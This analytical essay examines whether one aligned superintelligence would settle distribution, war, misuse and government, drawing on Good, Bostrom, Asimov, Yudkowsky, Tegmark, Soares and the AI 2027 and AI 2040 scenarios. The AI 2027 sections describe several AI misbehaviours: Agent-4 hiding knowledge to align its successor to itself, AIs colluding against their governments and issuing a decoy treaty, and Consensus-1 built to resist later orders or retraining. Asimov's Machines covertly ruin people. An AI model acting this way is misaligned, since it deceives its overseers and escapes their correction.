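# Aligned superintelligence as the solution to every other problem in optimistic AI scenarios

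## The claim that one aligned superintelligence settles everything else

Many writers about the future of artificial intelligence expect that someone will eventually build a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In the more hopeful scenarios, its goals are good for people, and most of the world's other problems end soon after it arrives. For example, researchers at one company might find a way, after years of work, to give their system the goal of improving human welfare, and switch it on. Eighteen months later, it has cured most cancers, every family has more money than it needs, the nuclear powers have dismantled their warheads, and nobody can get hold of a dangerous virus. The researchers solved only the problem of giving the system the right goals, and no one in the story negotiates the disarmament treaty, passes the law that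 pays the families, or runs for office.

The usual name for that single problem is alignment. A system is aligned when it pursues the goals that somebody intends it to pursue, and a good deal turns on who the somebody is. If the word stays as loose as it usually does, the claim behind the story goes like this:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence, probably before the world has solved its other large problems.
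2. The superintelligence will be either aligned or misaligned.
3. If it is misaligned, people will permanently lose control of their future, and the other problems will no longer be theirs to solve.
4. If it is aligned, it will solve the other problems, or people will solve them by using it.
5. Alignment is therefore the one problem that people have to solve without its help.

The "other problems" could be almost anything, but four bear most directly on whether a future is good to live in. Distribution is about who gets the wealth that AI produces. Relations between states include war, arms races and the fear that a rival will get ahead. Misuse means that a person or group uses a powerful technology, such as an engineered virus, against others. Government is about who makes binding decisions and how everyone else can check or remove those people.

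### From the "last invention" to "all or nothing"

The British mathematician I. J. Good had already made most of the modern claim in a lecture at IBM. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) argued that once a machine could design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. The outcome would be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines dealt with those problems. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

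Good's better-known statement, in a 1965 paper, defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage tend to leave out this condition, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book on the dangers of AI.

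Good required the machine to be docile, which is a kind of obedience. He was asking for a machine that people could control, which is different from one that acts for everyone's benefit whatever its owners say. The condition is also slightly circular, because a machine that gives honest advice on how to control it is already cooperative in the way that matters most, and Good did not explain how anyone would get that far. His famous sentence is also about inventions, and a world that needs no more inventors could still need judges, tax collectors and diplomats. Good was more cautious about social problems in the 1965 paper. He wrote that the machines would create some and "might" also be able to solve them, along with those caused by microbes and men.

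The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) mentions a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation, which seems to leave states as the cooperating parties. It also suggests that people start an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. Good's 1965 paper had opened by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, but by 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award, which Barrat read among Good's papers, he suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival", because international competition would leave people unable to prevent a takeover by machines. In the hopeful story, the aligned machine ends rivalry between states, whereas the older Good expected that rivalry to make people lose control first.

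*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the current version of the claim its name, the "all-or-nothing" view, and describes it as common among people who expect superintelligence. They think outcomes depend on alignment alone. Either people fail to align AI and lose their power for good, or they succeed and then use AI to solve everything else. The paper cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, and the AI researcher Beth Barnes as sources for the view. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject it, chiefly because some problems will arrive, and some chances to deal with them will pass, before an aligned superintelligence is there to help. They sort the challenges of very fast technological change under ten headings, only one of which is AI takeover. Others are highly destructive technologies, the concentration of power in a few human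 hands, the division of resources in space, and the treatment of digital minds that may deserve moral concern.

The claim is hard to dispute, however, if "aligned" is defined generously enough. If a system knows better than anyone how to end hunger, wants to end it, and faces nobody who could stop it, then hunger will end unless the task is physically impossible. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that one superintelligence exists, cares about what is good for people and can get its way, which can be called the single premise. The premise combines ability, power and good will, and a system could have any one of them without the others. The either/or in the numbered list also leaves out systems that pursue most of what matters and neglect the rest, as well as systems whose goals please some people and appal others.

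### Ability, power and goals

*Superintelligence* refers only to ability. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the word for AI that is far better than any human expert at basically any cognitive task where such superiority is possible. This excludes noughts and crosses, which a careful child can already play perfectly. The system need not be as clever as the laws of physics allow. The definition also doesn't give it factories, legal authority or an army, and some of what people hope for requires those things or experiments that take time. Carlsmith defines the benefits of superintelligence as the good things such systems could do if they tried and people let them. People may not let them; for example, regulation can stop an AI from building houses just as it stops a builder.

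*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, listed several possible forms, among them a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. The machine qualifies only if no other entity can threaten its existence or thwart its plans. If five companies each had a superintelligence, none of the machines would be a singleton, and neither would a lone superintelligence that its owner could switch off.

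The concept is useful here because every singleton could solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but no party can safely go first. Bostrom's examples include arms races, a race to seize resources in space, and extreme inequality, where one state or group gets a decisive technological lead and uses it to appropriate enormous resources. A singleton might not use this capacity, however. Bostrom wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that when one goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. He also imagined a singleton that people hardly notice, which enforces a few background conditions such as security and otherwise leaves them to their own pursuits. A superintelligent singleton would therefore not have to look like a tyrant or even a government. The strongest version of the hopeful story involves this kind of machine, so objecting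 only to machines giving orders is not enough to answer it.

Alignment is the word that causes the most trouble, because it has at least three targets:

- *An operator's task preferences.* The system does the job that its user sets, in the way the user would like, whether the job is a poem or a tax return.
- *Human values.* The system acts on what people in general care about, including people who are not its users.
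- *Idealised values.* The system acts on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, which some writers hope would also settle their disagreements.

Alignment to an operator's wishes is called intent alignment, and the other two targets both count as value alignment. Today's commercial systems are much closer to intent alignment, for a practical reason. A company can collect thousands of examples of well-written emails and correct computer code and pay people to grade new ones, but nobody has a comparable set of graded examples of a just society.

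Suppose a system hits the task-preference target perfectly. A shipping company rents it to run a fleet as cheaply as possible. The system does so honestly, accepts every correction and never seeks power for itself. The company dismisses most of its staff and pays the savings to its shareholders. A navy rents a second copy to plan a blockade, and the opposing navy rents a third to break it. A customer uses a plausible cover story to get help with a chemical process that is a step towards making a nerve agent. The shipping company, now extremely rich, has its copy draft a bill that a friendly minister will put before parliament. Every customer got what it asked for and no AI went rogue, yet the distribution of wealth, relations between states, misuse and government are all as unsettled as before, and probably more so. Developers do train their systems to refuse some harmful requests, which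 would help with the nerve agent if the system saw through the story, but would not help the dismissed staff.

A defender of the all-or-nothing view can fairly and consistently reply that nobody expected utopia from a system like that, and that "aligned" always meant value alignment. But then achieving alignment in the sense most engineers have in mind is no longer enough for the argument's good outcome, and the defender has to explain why the first superintelligence would have the more demanding kind.

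Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem shows how far apart the two senses are. People have solved it when they have built superintelligent agents, avoided a loss of control in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, and become able to draw out the agents' main useful abilities safely. Carlsmith requires only that people have access to the main benefits. The problem counts as solved even if people could have used the system to cure cancer and did not, or if a totalitarian regime has the system and uses it mainly for bad ends. It can also be solved without people being safe for the next few decades, because a less careful developer may already have let a rogue system loose. Carlsmith most hopes to gain superintelligent help, including help with governance, coordination and wise decisions about what to do next. This hope is more modest than the one in the numbered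 list, since somebody still has to ask for the help and act on it.

### Asking what produces each good thing

Readers can apply these distinctions to an optimistic scenario by asking what produces each good outcome in the text. It may be the system's ability, as when a machine finds a proof or designs a better battery. It may be the system's good will, if the machine chooses to share what it could have kept, or its unrivalled power, if nobody can refuse or resist. Or it may be an institution that the author describes separately, such as a court, a treaty or a tax, with people who run it and some account of why others comply. Many outcomes will have more than one source, so the reader can remove the sources one at a time and check whether the outcome would still occur.

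Scenarios often give no cause for an outcome. If a text states only that "poverty disappeared", the entry is "no cause given", even if the reader suspects that the AI was responsible. Institutions in a scenario may also depend on the AI's goodwill, as a court does if the AI designed it, appoints its judges and carries out its rulings. An institution counts as a separate source only if it would keep working even if the AI's goals were worse than everyone had hoped. The method is also limited to what a text depicts, and an author may describe an admirable treaty that real governments would break within a month.

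In producing a cure for Alzheimer's disease that reaches everyone, ability matters most for the discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse give drug discovery as a case where it makes sense to wait for better AI. Even so, they expect AI to speed up drug development less than mathematics or computer science, because it needs slow and expensive experiments in which patients take the drug and researchers observe what happens to them.

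The speed of drug approval already depends on institutional rules. In a footnote on the American rollout of COVID vaccines, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Better chemistry would not have shortened that notice period. If a cure is on sale within a week in some scenario, someone must therefore have changed the regulator's rules or bypassed them, and the reader can ask who did that and by what right.

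The word "everyone" raises the hardest questions, because an author can write the same happy sentence on top of very different machinery:

| What the story shows | What gets the cure to people | If the system served only its owner |
|---|---|---|
| The system invents the cure and sends it free to every country, and no government can block it | Ability, good will and unrivalled power | The cure exists, and the owner decides who gets it |
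| A company asks its system for a cure, patents it and sells it | Ability, and the company's wish for profit | Nothing changes: buyers get the cure, and "everyone" was never true |
| The company sells the cure, and health services buy enough for all under a treaty that the story describes | Ability and an institution | Nothing changes as long as the treaty holds and the company has to honour it |

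The patient in a poor country depends on the single premise only in the first of these stories. In the treaty version, the patient depends on governments that can still tax, bargain with and enforce a contract against a company that owns a superintelligence. That is also hard to achieve, but people know something about how to do it, and they can start before the superintelligence exists.

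## Stories and proposals in which one superintelligence runs the world

Some writers openly assume a single well-meaning superintelligence with nobody above it and explain, in varying detail, how it ends war or poverty. They disagree about how much it would have to do. Their versions range from a system that plans the whole economy to one that forbids a few acts and otherwise leaves people alone.

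### Peace through economic planning

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when four Regions under a World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, have replaced national governments. Each Region has a Machine, an enormous calculating robot that works out what people there should grow, mine and build. The Machines obey Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Famine and unemployment have disappeared. Byerley thinks it no longer matters who owns industry, since any sensible owner would run it as the Machine advises.

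The plot concerns small economic faults. The world has 20,000 tons too much steel, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is producing less than it should. Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of industrialists and others who resent taking instructions, and he plans to outlaw it. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him that this will not work and is unnecessary. She believes the Machines already expect certain managers to disobey and adjust their instructions to allow for it. She thinks the Machines cause the faults deliberately, to ease the Society's members out of positions of influence. One member loses his iodine plant and takes a lower-paid job with the competitor. The Machines do no more harm than they must, and they do it because losing the Machines would harm humanity more than anything else.

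Distribution in this world depends on the Machines' ability and good will, and it is less equal than Byerley's speeches suggest. The East lives largely on flavoured yeast, and Europe's vice-co-ordinator calls the continent an economic appendage of the North. Byerley credits the end of the old ideological wars to robots and space travel, which made the quarrel between capitalism and communism seem pointless, while the Machines prevent new wars by keeping the economy stable. The Regions formed a Federation in 2044, but the vice-co-ordinator for the East calls his post a sinecure because the Machine does all the work, so the Federation would be little protection if the Machines' goals were bad. Asimov even hints that Byerley is a robot. The story hardly discusses misuse, apart from the supposed sabotage.

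The Machines have no army, and Byerley points out that they cannot force anyone to obey. Calvin replies that control of the economy is the greatest weapon. There are four Machines, but together they come close to being a singleton, because they follow the same Law and each relies on the others' figures. Bostrom says a singleton could form without a central office if all the sufficiently advanced agents came to share the same goals.

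Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, places the story in the years just after governments founded the United Nations, whose Security Council could give UN members binding orders. Reger sees it as the start of Asimov's attraction to systems that keep people cooperating, even against their inclinations. Asimov defended this attraction in a 1987 editorial, writing that somebody was going to govern him and that he would vote for a distant bureaucrat over the neighbourhood bully.

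That preference is reasonable if the bureaucrat is decent, but Asimov's later fiction gives grounds for doubt. In a 1974 story, which Reger also discusses, two robots reason that they are more rational than people, so they better deserve the name "human" and robots should obey them. They keep the First Law but change the meaning of "human" in it. In the 1950 story, concern for humanity as a whole led to one man losing his iodine plant. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the same concern leads a robot to let a plot go ahead that will slowly make the Earth uninhabitable, because it and another robot reason that humanity would gain by spreading through the galaxy.

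Calvin does not claim to know where the Machines are heading. She says people might be happiest in a farming society or a caste-ridden one, in which case the Machines will take them there, preferably without telling them. She finds this wonderful and Byerley finds it horrible, and Asimov leaves their disagreement unresolved.

### One operating system for the Solar System

Half a century later, the idea reappeared as a serious proposal in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which described how to build an AI whose goals are good for people and what it might do once it was far more capable than any human group. Yudkowsky thought it would probably bring about the "Sysop Scenario", in which one underlying operating system runs the Solar System. A sysop, or system operator, administers a shared computer and can stop any user from wrecking it for the rest.

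The argument starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in thousands of independent, peaceful communities called polises. Yudkowsky objected that Egan never explains why they are at peace. People who are free, rich and immortal could still start a war, and it takes only one aggressor. The outcome then depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage at the limits of technology.

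If attack has the advantage over defence, independent communities cannot last. Suppose that each new superintelligence founds its own polis, and that a small fraction of them are aggressive. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades comes up. Eventually an aggressor appears and conquers everyone who lacks perfect defences. The argument works for any fixed chance above zero. If each new polis has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of having no aggressors is about 37% among a hundred of them and less than 1% among five hundred.

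If defence has the advantage, aggressors can do little, but outsiders also can't stop a ruler who creates trillions of conscious beings inside an impregnable polis and tortures them. Yudkowsky thought this even worse. A single operating system beneath all the communities removes both dangers, because it blocks any action that would harm an unwilling person. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but if they tried to turn it into, say, a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that the picture sounded like a child's fantasy, and meant it only to show that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

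The proposal is surprisingly specific about distribution. The system develops nanotechnology, becomes the Sysop, and spreads its machinery across the Earth. Everyone can then either stay on Earth or become software and receive one six-billionth of the Solar System (the world's population was then about six billion). Money would not count. Yudkowsky also saw that people who can copy themselves instantly could divide their shares into almost nothing within seconds. In a footnote, he therefore has the system track property and forbid anyone to create a new person without giving that person a minimum allotment of computing power.

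In this scenario, the Sysop prevents misuse because nothing can rival its power, and it gives people equal shares because it is benevolent. The property rules resemble an institution, but they would fail if the Sysop did, because it wrote them and enforces them. The scenario offers no separate solution for relations between states, because states no longer matter, and it includes no courts or votes. Only people alive at the changeover get equal shares. Later arrivals get whatever their creators give them, subject to a minimum. A child with one cautious parent could be millions of times richer than one whose parent made a million copies. Some people would call that fair and others would want to tax it, but in Yudkowsky's version they could petition only the Sysop.

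Yudkowsky argued that people abuse power because evolution gave them the habit, and that an AI could be trusted with so much power because it would have no such history. He acknowledged that his conclusion depended on this. He also thought the AI, rather than its programmers, should decide whether to adopt the Sysop Scenario. The AI would choose it as a means to good ends, and would choose many separate civilisations instead if it found that no single entity can be trusted with power or that relying on one is unsafe. This takes the usual objections seriously by treating them as factual questions, but it leaves the AI to judge whether it can itself be trusted.

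The AI's good will therefore has to be extremely reliable. The later post *What I Think, If Not Why* asks for a guarantee that the AI's values will survive as it rewrites itself a billion times. It also rules out giving the AI the programmers' favourite ideas, such as libertarianism or socialism. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already changed the goal to humanity's idealised values.

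*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* also contains a much more modest hope. Yudkowsky wrote that a Sysop would do away with problems "entirely", but that even without one, trustworthy AIs working within ordinary society would make the world considerably calmer. A friendly AI employed as a nanotechnology researcher would work eagerly on defences and refuse to design weapons. Such AIs would need much less power than a Sysop, but they would only reduce the four problems.

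### Why a supreme enforcer would end races and wars

The best argument for a single ruling system rests on coordination problems, not on the system's kindness or cleverness. Suppose two states each decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds it, each gets a benefit of 3. If both build it, they have spent money without becoming safer, and each gets 1. If only one builds it, that state gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other state does, building is better by 1, so both build and each gets 1 instead of 3.

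If an enforcer detects a weapons programme with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *p*, building is no longer worthwhile once *q* × *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4 and a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2, so neither state builds, even if they detest each other. The enforcer therefore rarely has to punish anybody.

Among states of equal power, it is hard to find one willing to punish offenders. Sanctions are expensive, so each state would rather leave them to others, and a strong offender can retaliate. A singleton has neither problem, because by definition it can defeat any challenger and has no peers to leave enforcement to. Its supremacy therefore removes arms races, free riding on enforcement, and wars between powers of similar strength, which no treaty has ever done.

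An enforcer that punishes only one of the two states would also end the race, but that state would get 0 while its rival got 4. Whether the states end up there or with 3 each depends entirely on the enforcer's goals.

Bostrom extends the case to slower kinds of competition. Evolution favours whatever reproduces best, and nothing guarantees that people would admire the winners. Over a long enough time, beings that love music or spend time with friends might lose out to beings that only work and copy themselves. A singleton could prevent this by changing which traits help beings reproduce. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also argues that a patient agent that takes care to avoid catastrophe and faces no intelligent opposition would need a rather low level of ability to colonise and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe. An agent with no rivals can act slowly and carefully without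 being overtaken, which competitors usually cannot.

### Futures with and without a ruling AI

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) is useful here because Tegmark deliberately varied who is in charge. It sketches twelve futures, and these six make the best comparison:

| Scenario | Who is supreme | How people live |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | One AI, openly | The AI ends poverty, enforces strict universal rules, and lets people choose among sectors with different ways of life |
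| Protector god | One AI, in hiding | The AI steers events towards human happiness while people believe they are in control |
| Gatekeeper | One AI with one task | The AI stops anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can |
| Enslaved god | The people who confine the AI | The AI makes vast wealth and new technology, for good or ill as its keepers choose |
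| Libertarian utopia | Nobody | People, cyborgs and superintelligent machines coexist under property rights |
| Egalitarian utopia | Nobody, as no superintelligence exists | People abolish property and receive a guaranteed income |

Tegmark's dictator and protector god scenarios depend almost entirely on the premise of an aligned superintelligence. His "zookeeper" scenario shows how much they depend on the AI's good will. In it, an AI as powerful as the dictator keeps some people alive much as a zoo keeps animals. They are miserable, though peace among them is presumably just as secure.

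The gatekeeper needs supreme power but only a narrow kind of good will. It prevents a rival superintelligence from arising and otherwise leaves people to tax, vote and fight as before. People who wanted a guaranteed income or a working system of arms control would still have to build them, as they would today. The drawback is that technology can never advance beyond a certain point.

In the two utopias without a ruler, institutions produce the good life, and Tegmark saw that both are fragile. In the libertarian world, people's safety depends on far cleverer machines continuing to respect human property when they could take it. In the egalitarian world, somebody may eventually build a superintelligence and upset everything. A gatekeeper AI could prevent that, so the most stable future run by people might still include one AI that stops others from being built. The enslaved god scenario has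 a different weakness, since the quality of life depends on the people who control the AI.

### How Soares reaches near-certainty

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated how good the future would be with and without an aligned superintelligence. He grades futures on a scale from "Strong Utopia", which realises at least 95% of the future's potential value, down to "Strong Dystopia", which is about as bad as physics allows. If people solve all the problems of aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, Soares expects Strong Utopia with a probability that rounds to 100%. If they build one that isn't aligned in this way, he gives about a 90% chance of a universe with little or no conscious experience and about a 10% chance of something better. He calls the numbers rough and unstable.

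Soares also considered a future in which people never build superintelligence. He put the odds at four to one that aliens, or an AI built by aliens, would eventually overpower them. If nobody came, he thought people would probably do fine. His main worry in that case was that they might destroy themselves or fall under a permanent tyranny before learning how to prevent it. So he did not think war, misuse and bad government were hopeless without an aligned superintelligence. He thought unaided people would eventually muddle through to a future worth having, but one worth only a small fraction of what superintelligence could achieve.

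The near-certainty in the aligned case comes mostly from how Soares set up the question. He assumed that people had already solved every problem of aiming the system, including the political question of whose wishes to aim it at. A reader complained in the comments that this amounted to asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that creates good outcomes. Another participant replied that most people would agree with the estimate, and that any disagreement would probably be about the meaning of words such as "ideally" and "good". That seems right, so readers can learn very little from the 100% about how distribution or government would work.

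There must also be some fairly definite thing that people would ideally want. If they would still disagree after unlimited reflection, "aimed at what we'd ideally want" does not describe any single system. In the discussion below the essay, one of its defenders predicted that extrapolating only his own brain's wishes would give the same answer as extrapolating everyone's, partly because the universe holds far more than enough to satisfy anybody's selfish desires. Soares's figure depends on something close to this prediction being true.

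Strong Utopia also needs a system that can enforce its decisions. Soares hoped that one of the first very capable AIs would restrict everyone else from building more, which is roughly the gatekeeper's job. He called getting an AI to do one protective task the "easy" alignment problem and aiming it at open-ended goals the "hard" one, which people could then take as long as they needed to solve. He also thought an aligned system might set up some guardrails and hand most decisions about the future back to people. Strong Utopia would then still require an AI that nobody can override, but not one that governs from day to day.

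The two categories leave a large gap. An AI that does exactly what a shipping company tells it is not aimed at what people would ideally want, so the definition classes it as misaligned. Yet the forecast of an almost empty universe clearly concerns an AI that has escaped human control. Soares's numbers do not cover a world full of obedient systems whose owners quarrel.

### One basket

All these schemes make the future depend on a single design. Bostrom, who made much of the case for a singleton, also explained why a bad one would be hard to escape or reform. A badly run country today faces pressures that limit the damage. Better-run neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people can leave, new technology leaks in from abroad, and reformers can point to other countries and ask why theirs is poorer. None of these pressures would exist under a bad singleton, because there would be no other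 countries. Bostrom added that it could last for ever with good enough surveillance and control over people's minds.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could pull so far ahead of the others that it could take over. Hanson, an economist who drew on the study of growth, doubted it because most progress comes from many separate improvements that firms sell to one another or copy. He preferred a world of many AIs that trade and live under common laws, where people's safety does not depend on getting one mind's values exactly right. He also warned that people who expect the winner to take everything will treat their rivals as enemies in a total war, and may bring about the conflict they fear.

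The reply is that rivalry also does harm, and Hanson supplied some of the evidence. In a 1998 paper that Bostrom cites, he modelled a race to settle space in which nobody can hold back the competitors. Colonists who save resources arrive late and find the good places taken, so those who use up resources to travel faster come to dominate the frontier. Even if nobody is wicked or stupid, by the end they have used up much of what made space worth settling.

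The two sides disagree about how likely a singleton must be to turn out good before it is worth the risk. Suppose a good singleton is worth 100 and a bad one 0. If a world of rival powers is worth 40, the singleton is the better bet when its chance of turning out good is above 40%. If rivalry is worth 80, the chance has to be above 80%. If a bad singleton is worse than nothing, say −100, the threshold rises to 70% even with rivalry at 40. People who expect rivalry to end in catastrophe will therefore accept a riskier design than people who think the world copes fairly well.

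If each of a hundred separate societies is as likely to go wrong as the singleton, spreading people among them does not by itself increase the expected number who live in good ones. It only makes it less likely that everyone suffers together. Contact between societies can increase that number, because good societies can take in refugees from bad ones, or shame and outcompete them. But contact also lets bad societies conquer good ones, which is Yudkowsky's ace of spades. Twentieth-century history has examples of both, and it is hard to say which would be more common once some societies had superintelligent weapons designers.

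A close reading of the scenarios can show what a happy ending depends on. If Calvin is wrong about the Machines' motives, for example, nothing else in Asimov's story protects the people they have decided to ruin. But even a persuasive story is not evidence for or against a supreme system ever existing. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that some kind of singleton would eventually form, because human beings have organised themselves in ever larger units, from hunting bands to international bodies, and because better surveillance and reliable lie detection could make central control easier. He also noted that wider use of cryptography could make it harder.

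## AI 2027 and AI 2040 compared

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published two long scenarios that differ on whether political problems are dealt with before or after superintelligence arrives. In the happier ending of AI 2027, people solve alignment in about six months, and superintelligent systems then settle most other things. In AI 2040, governments start dealing with war, wealth and power eleven years before anyone builds a superintelligence. Four people worked on both, so the two scenarios do not come from rival camps.

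*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast in the form of a story. The team first wrote an ending in which a race between companies and countries leads to human extinction, then added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point. The team recommends neither ending. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI of human-level generality, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

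### How the slowdown ending reaches abundance

The story follows the fictional American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By October 2027, OpenBrain relies on a system called Agent-4 for its research and has begun to fear that Agent-4 is misaligned. The Oversight Committee that supervises the company votes 6–4 to slow down.

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and question each one about its earlier research. The copies cannot agree on a cover story, so they contradict one another. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had mostly learned how to read the inner workings of neural networks, and that it hid this knowledge so that it could align the next system to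 itself. OpenBrain shuts it down.

Safer-1, which replaces Agent-4, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, and is still misaligned, but its overseers would notice any serious plotting. They try many training methods on it, read the thoughts that each one produces, and keep what works. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. Safer-2 can understand the reasoning of Safer-3, which people can no longer follow, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, in April 2028. By then AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The good outcome therefore depends on trustworthiness carrying over from each system to the next, and AI 2027 admits that its technical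 assumptions are optimistic.

Safer-4 is aligned to the people in charge of the project. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry, to close the most advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The reorganised committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and its formal orders outrank those of any individual leader. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, so it is hard for any of them to use a superintelligence to plot against the others.

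This is intent alignment with a committee as the operator. The members discuss whether they could rewrite the system's instructions to balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans. They mostly avoid answering because they have more urgent business.

In AI 2027, peace between the United States and China comes from a deal between their AIs. In December 2027 diplomats consider a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, and both countries are already working on the technical means of enforcement. But neither government wants to be seen giving in or trusts the other to be honest, so they do nothing. Two months later the President decides to try to win outright. In July 2028 DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, secretly tells Safer-4, the American one, that it does not care about China and offers to betray the country. The two AIs divide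 the resources of space roughly according to power, with most going to Safer-4. DeepCent-2 is also willing to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more.

Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the bargain, regardless of later orders or retraining. They also write a public treaty as a decoy. Both countries replace their AI chips with new ones that run only Consensus-1, and each checks that the other has done so. Once most chips in both countries run it, a government would have to win a civil war against its own machines before it could attack the other. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

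Consensus-1 is close to the supreme enforcer that in theory ends arms races, but the settlement it upholds favours America and depends on China having failed at alignment. If DeepCent-2 had been as loyal to Beijing as Safer-4 is to Washington, the two systems might still have struck a deal, but DeepCent-2 would have been unlikely to bargain away its own government. In 2030 the AIs sabotage Beijing's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup supported by drones leads to elections. Other countries then join a federal world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

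In AI 2027, wealth comes mostly from Safer-4's ability. Copies of it in government manage job losses so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced, and tax revenue grows as fast as the economy. By 2029, a basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. AI 2027 gives only a thin explanation for this sharing, which is that politicians who take Safer-4's advice in effect become "uncharacteristically" generous. Inequality still soars, and even the richest tycoon ranks below the tiny group that controls the AIs.

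The main safeguard against misuse is keeping the most powerful models from the public. When asked for the most dangerous thing it could do, Safer-3 describes how to make mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. The public gets a smaller version of Safer-4, and a superintelligent surveillance system later focuses mostly on real crime. Both the restricted access and the surveillance would work just as well for a committee with bad aims.

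**Government** depends on the committee's restraint. Before the 2028 election, its members agree to give both major parties the same AI help, partly from idealism and partly because someone might leak the story if they refused. The Vice President, who was well behind in March, wins largely because of the peace treaty. In an appendix on who rules the future, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this arrangement cannot last. Either the committee gives up its power, perhaps to Congress first, or it uses the AIs to end democracy and could then probably stay in control indefinitely. They find both outcomes plausible and think the members would most likely have decided between them privately in 2028.

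Fifteen months later, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described the group's earlier scenario as a prediction that the race would end in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". That is harsher than the 2025 appendix, which left open a return to democracy. The group therefore no longer counts its happy ending as a good one, even though in that ending the alignment work succeeds, the great powers are at peace and everyone has enough.

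A variant from January 2026 drops the assumption of one leading AI on each side and has several superhuman AIs bargaining for control. The bargain in *AI 2027* was simple partly because DeepCent-2 cared little about what happened to Earth, so the two systems wanted different things. Suppose that three AIs hold 45%, 30% and 25% of the power, and only the weakest cares about people. If each AI's share matches its power, the weakest gets a quarter of everything, which could still be a wonderful future if it includes Earth. But any two of the three can defeat the third, so the two that do not care about people could agree to leave it with nothing. When several AIs bargain, an aligned superintelligence therefore protects people only if it is also strong or useful enough for the others to include it.

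### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, is a recommendation. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence raises.

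In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo set out the plan's four principles: governments should buy time, make AI research open, spread the technology widely and keep its development reversible.

Plan A slows AI development in stages. According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest by the blogger hardlyworking1 that quotes the plan at length, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and everyone stops training new models. Existing models can keep running, so inspectors mainly have to tell whether a data centre is running a model or training a new one. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules. Companies pause again when AI reaches the level of human experts, and people use those systems to work on alignment for years before building anything stronger. On the plan's default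 trajectory, only two months separate AI that outperforms the best experts from superintelligence. Safer-3 and Safer-4 are also two months apart in *AI 2027*, so Plan A extends the story's most dangerous period from two months to years.

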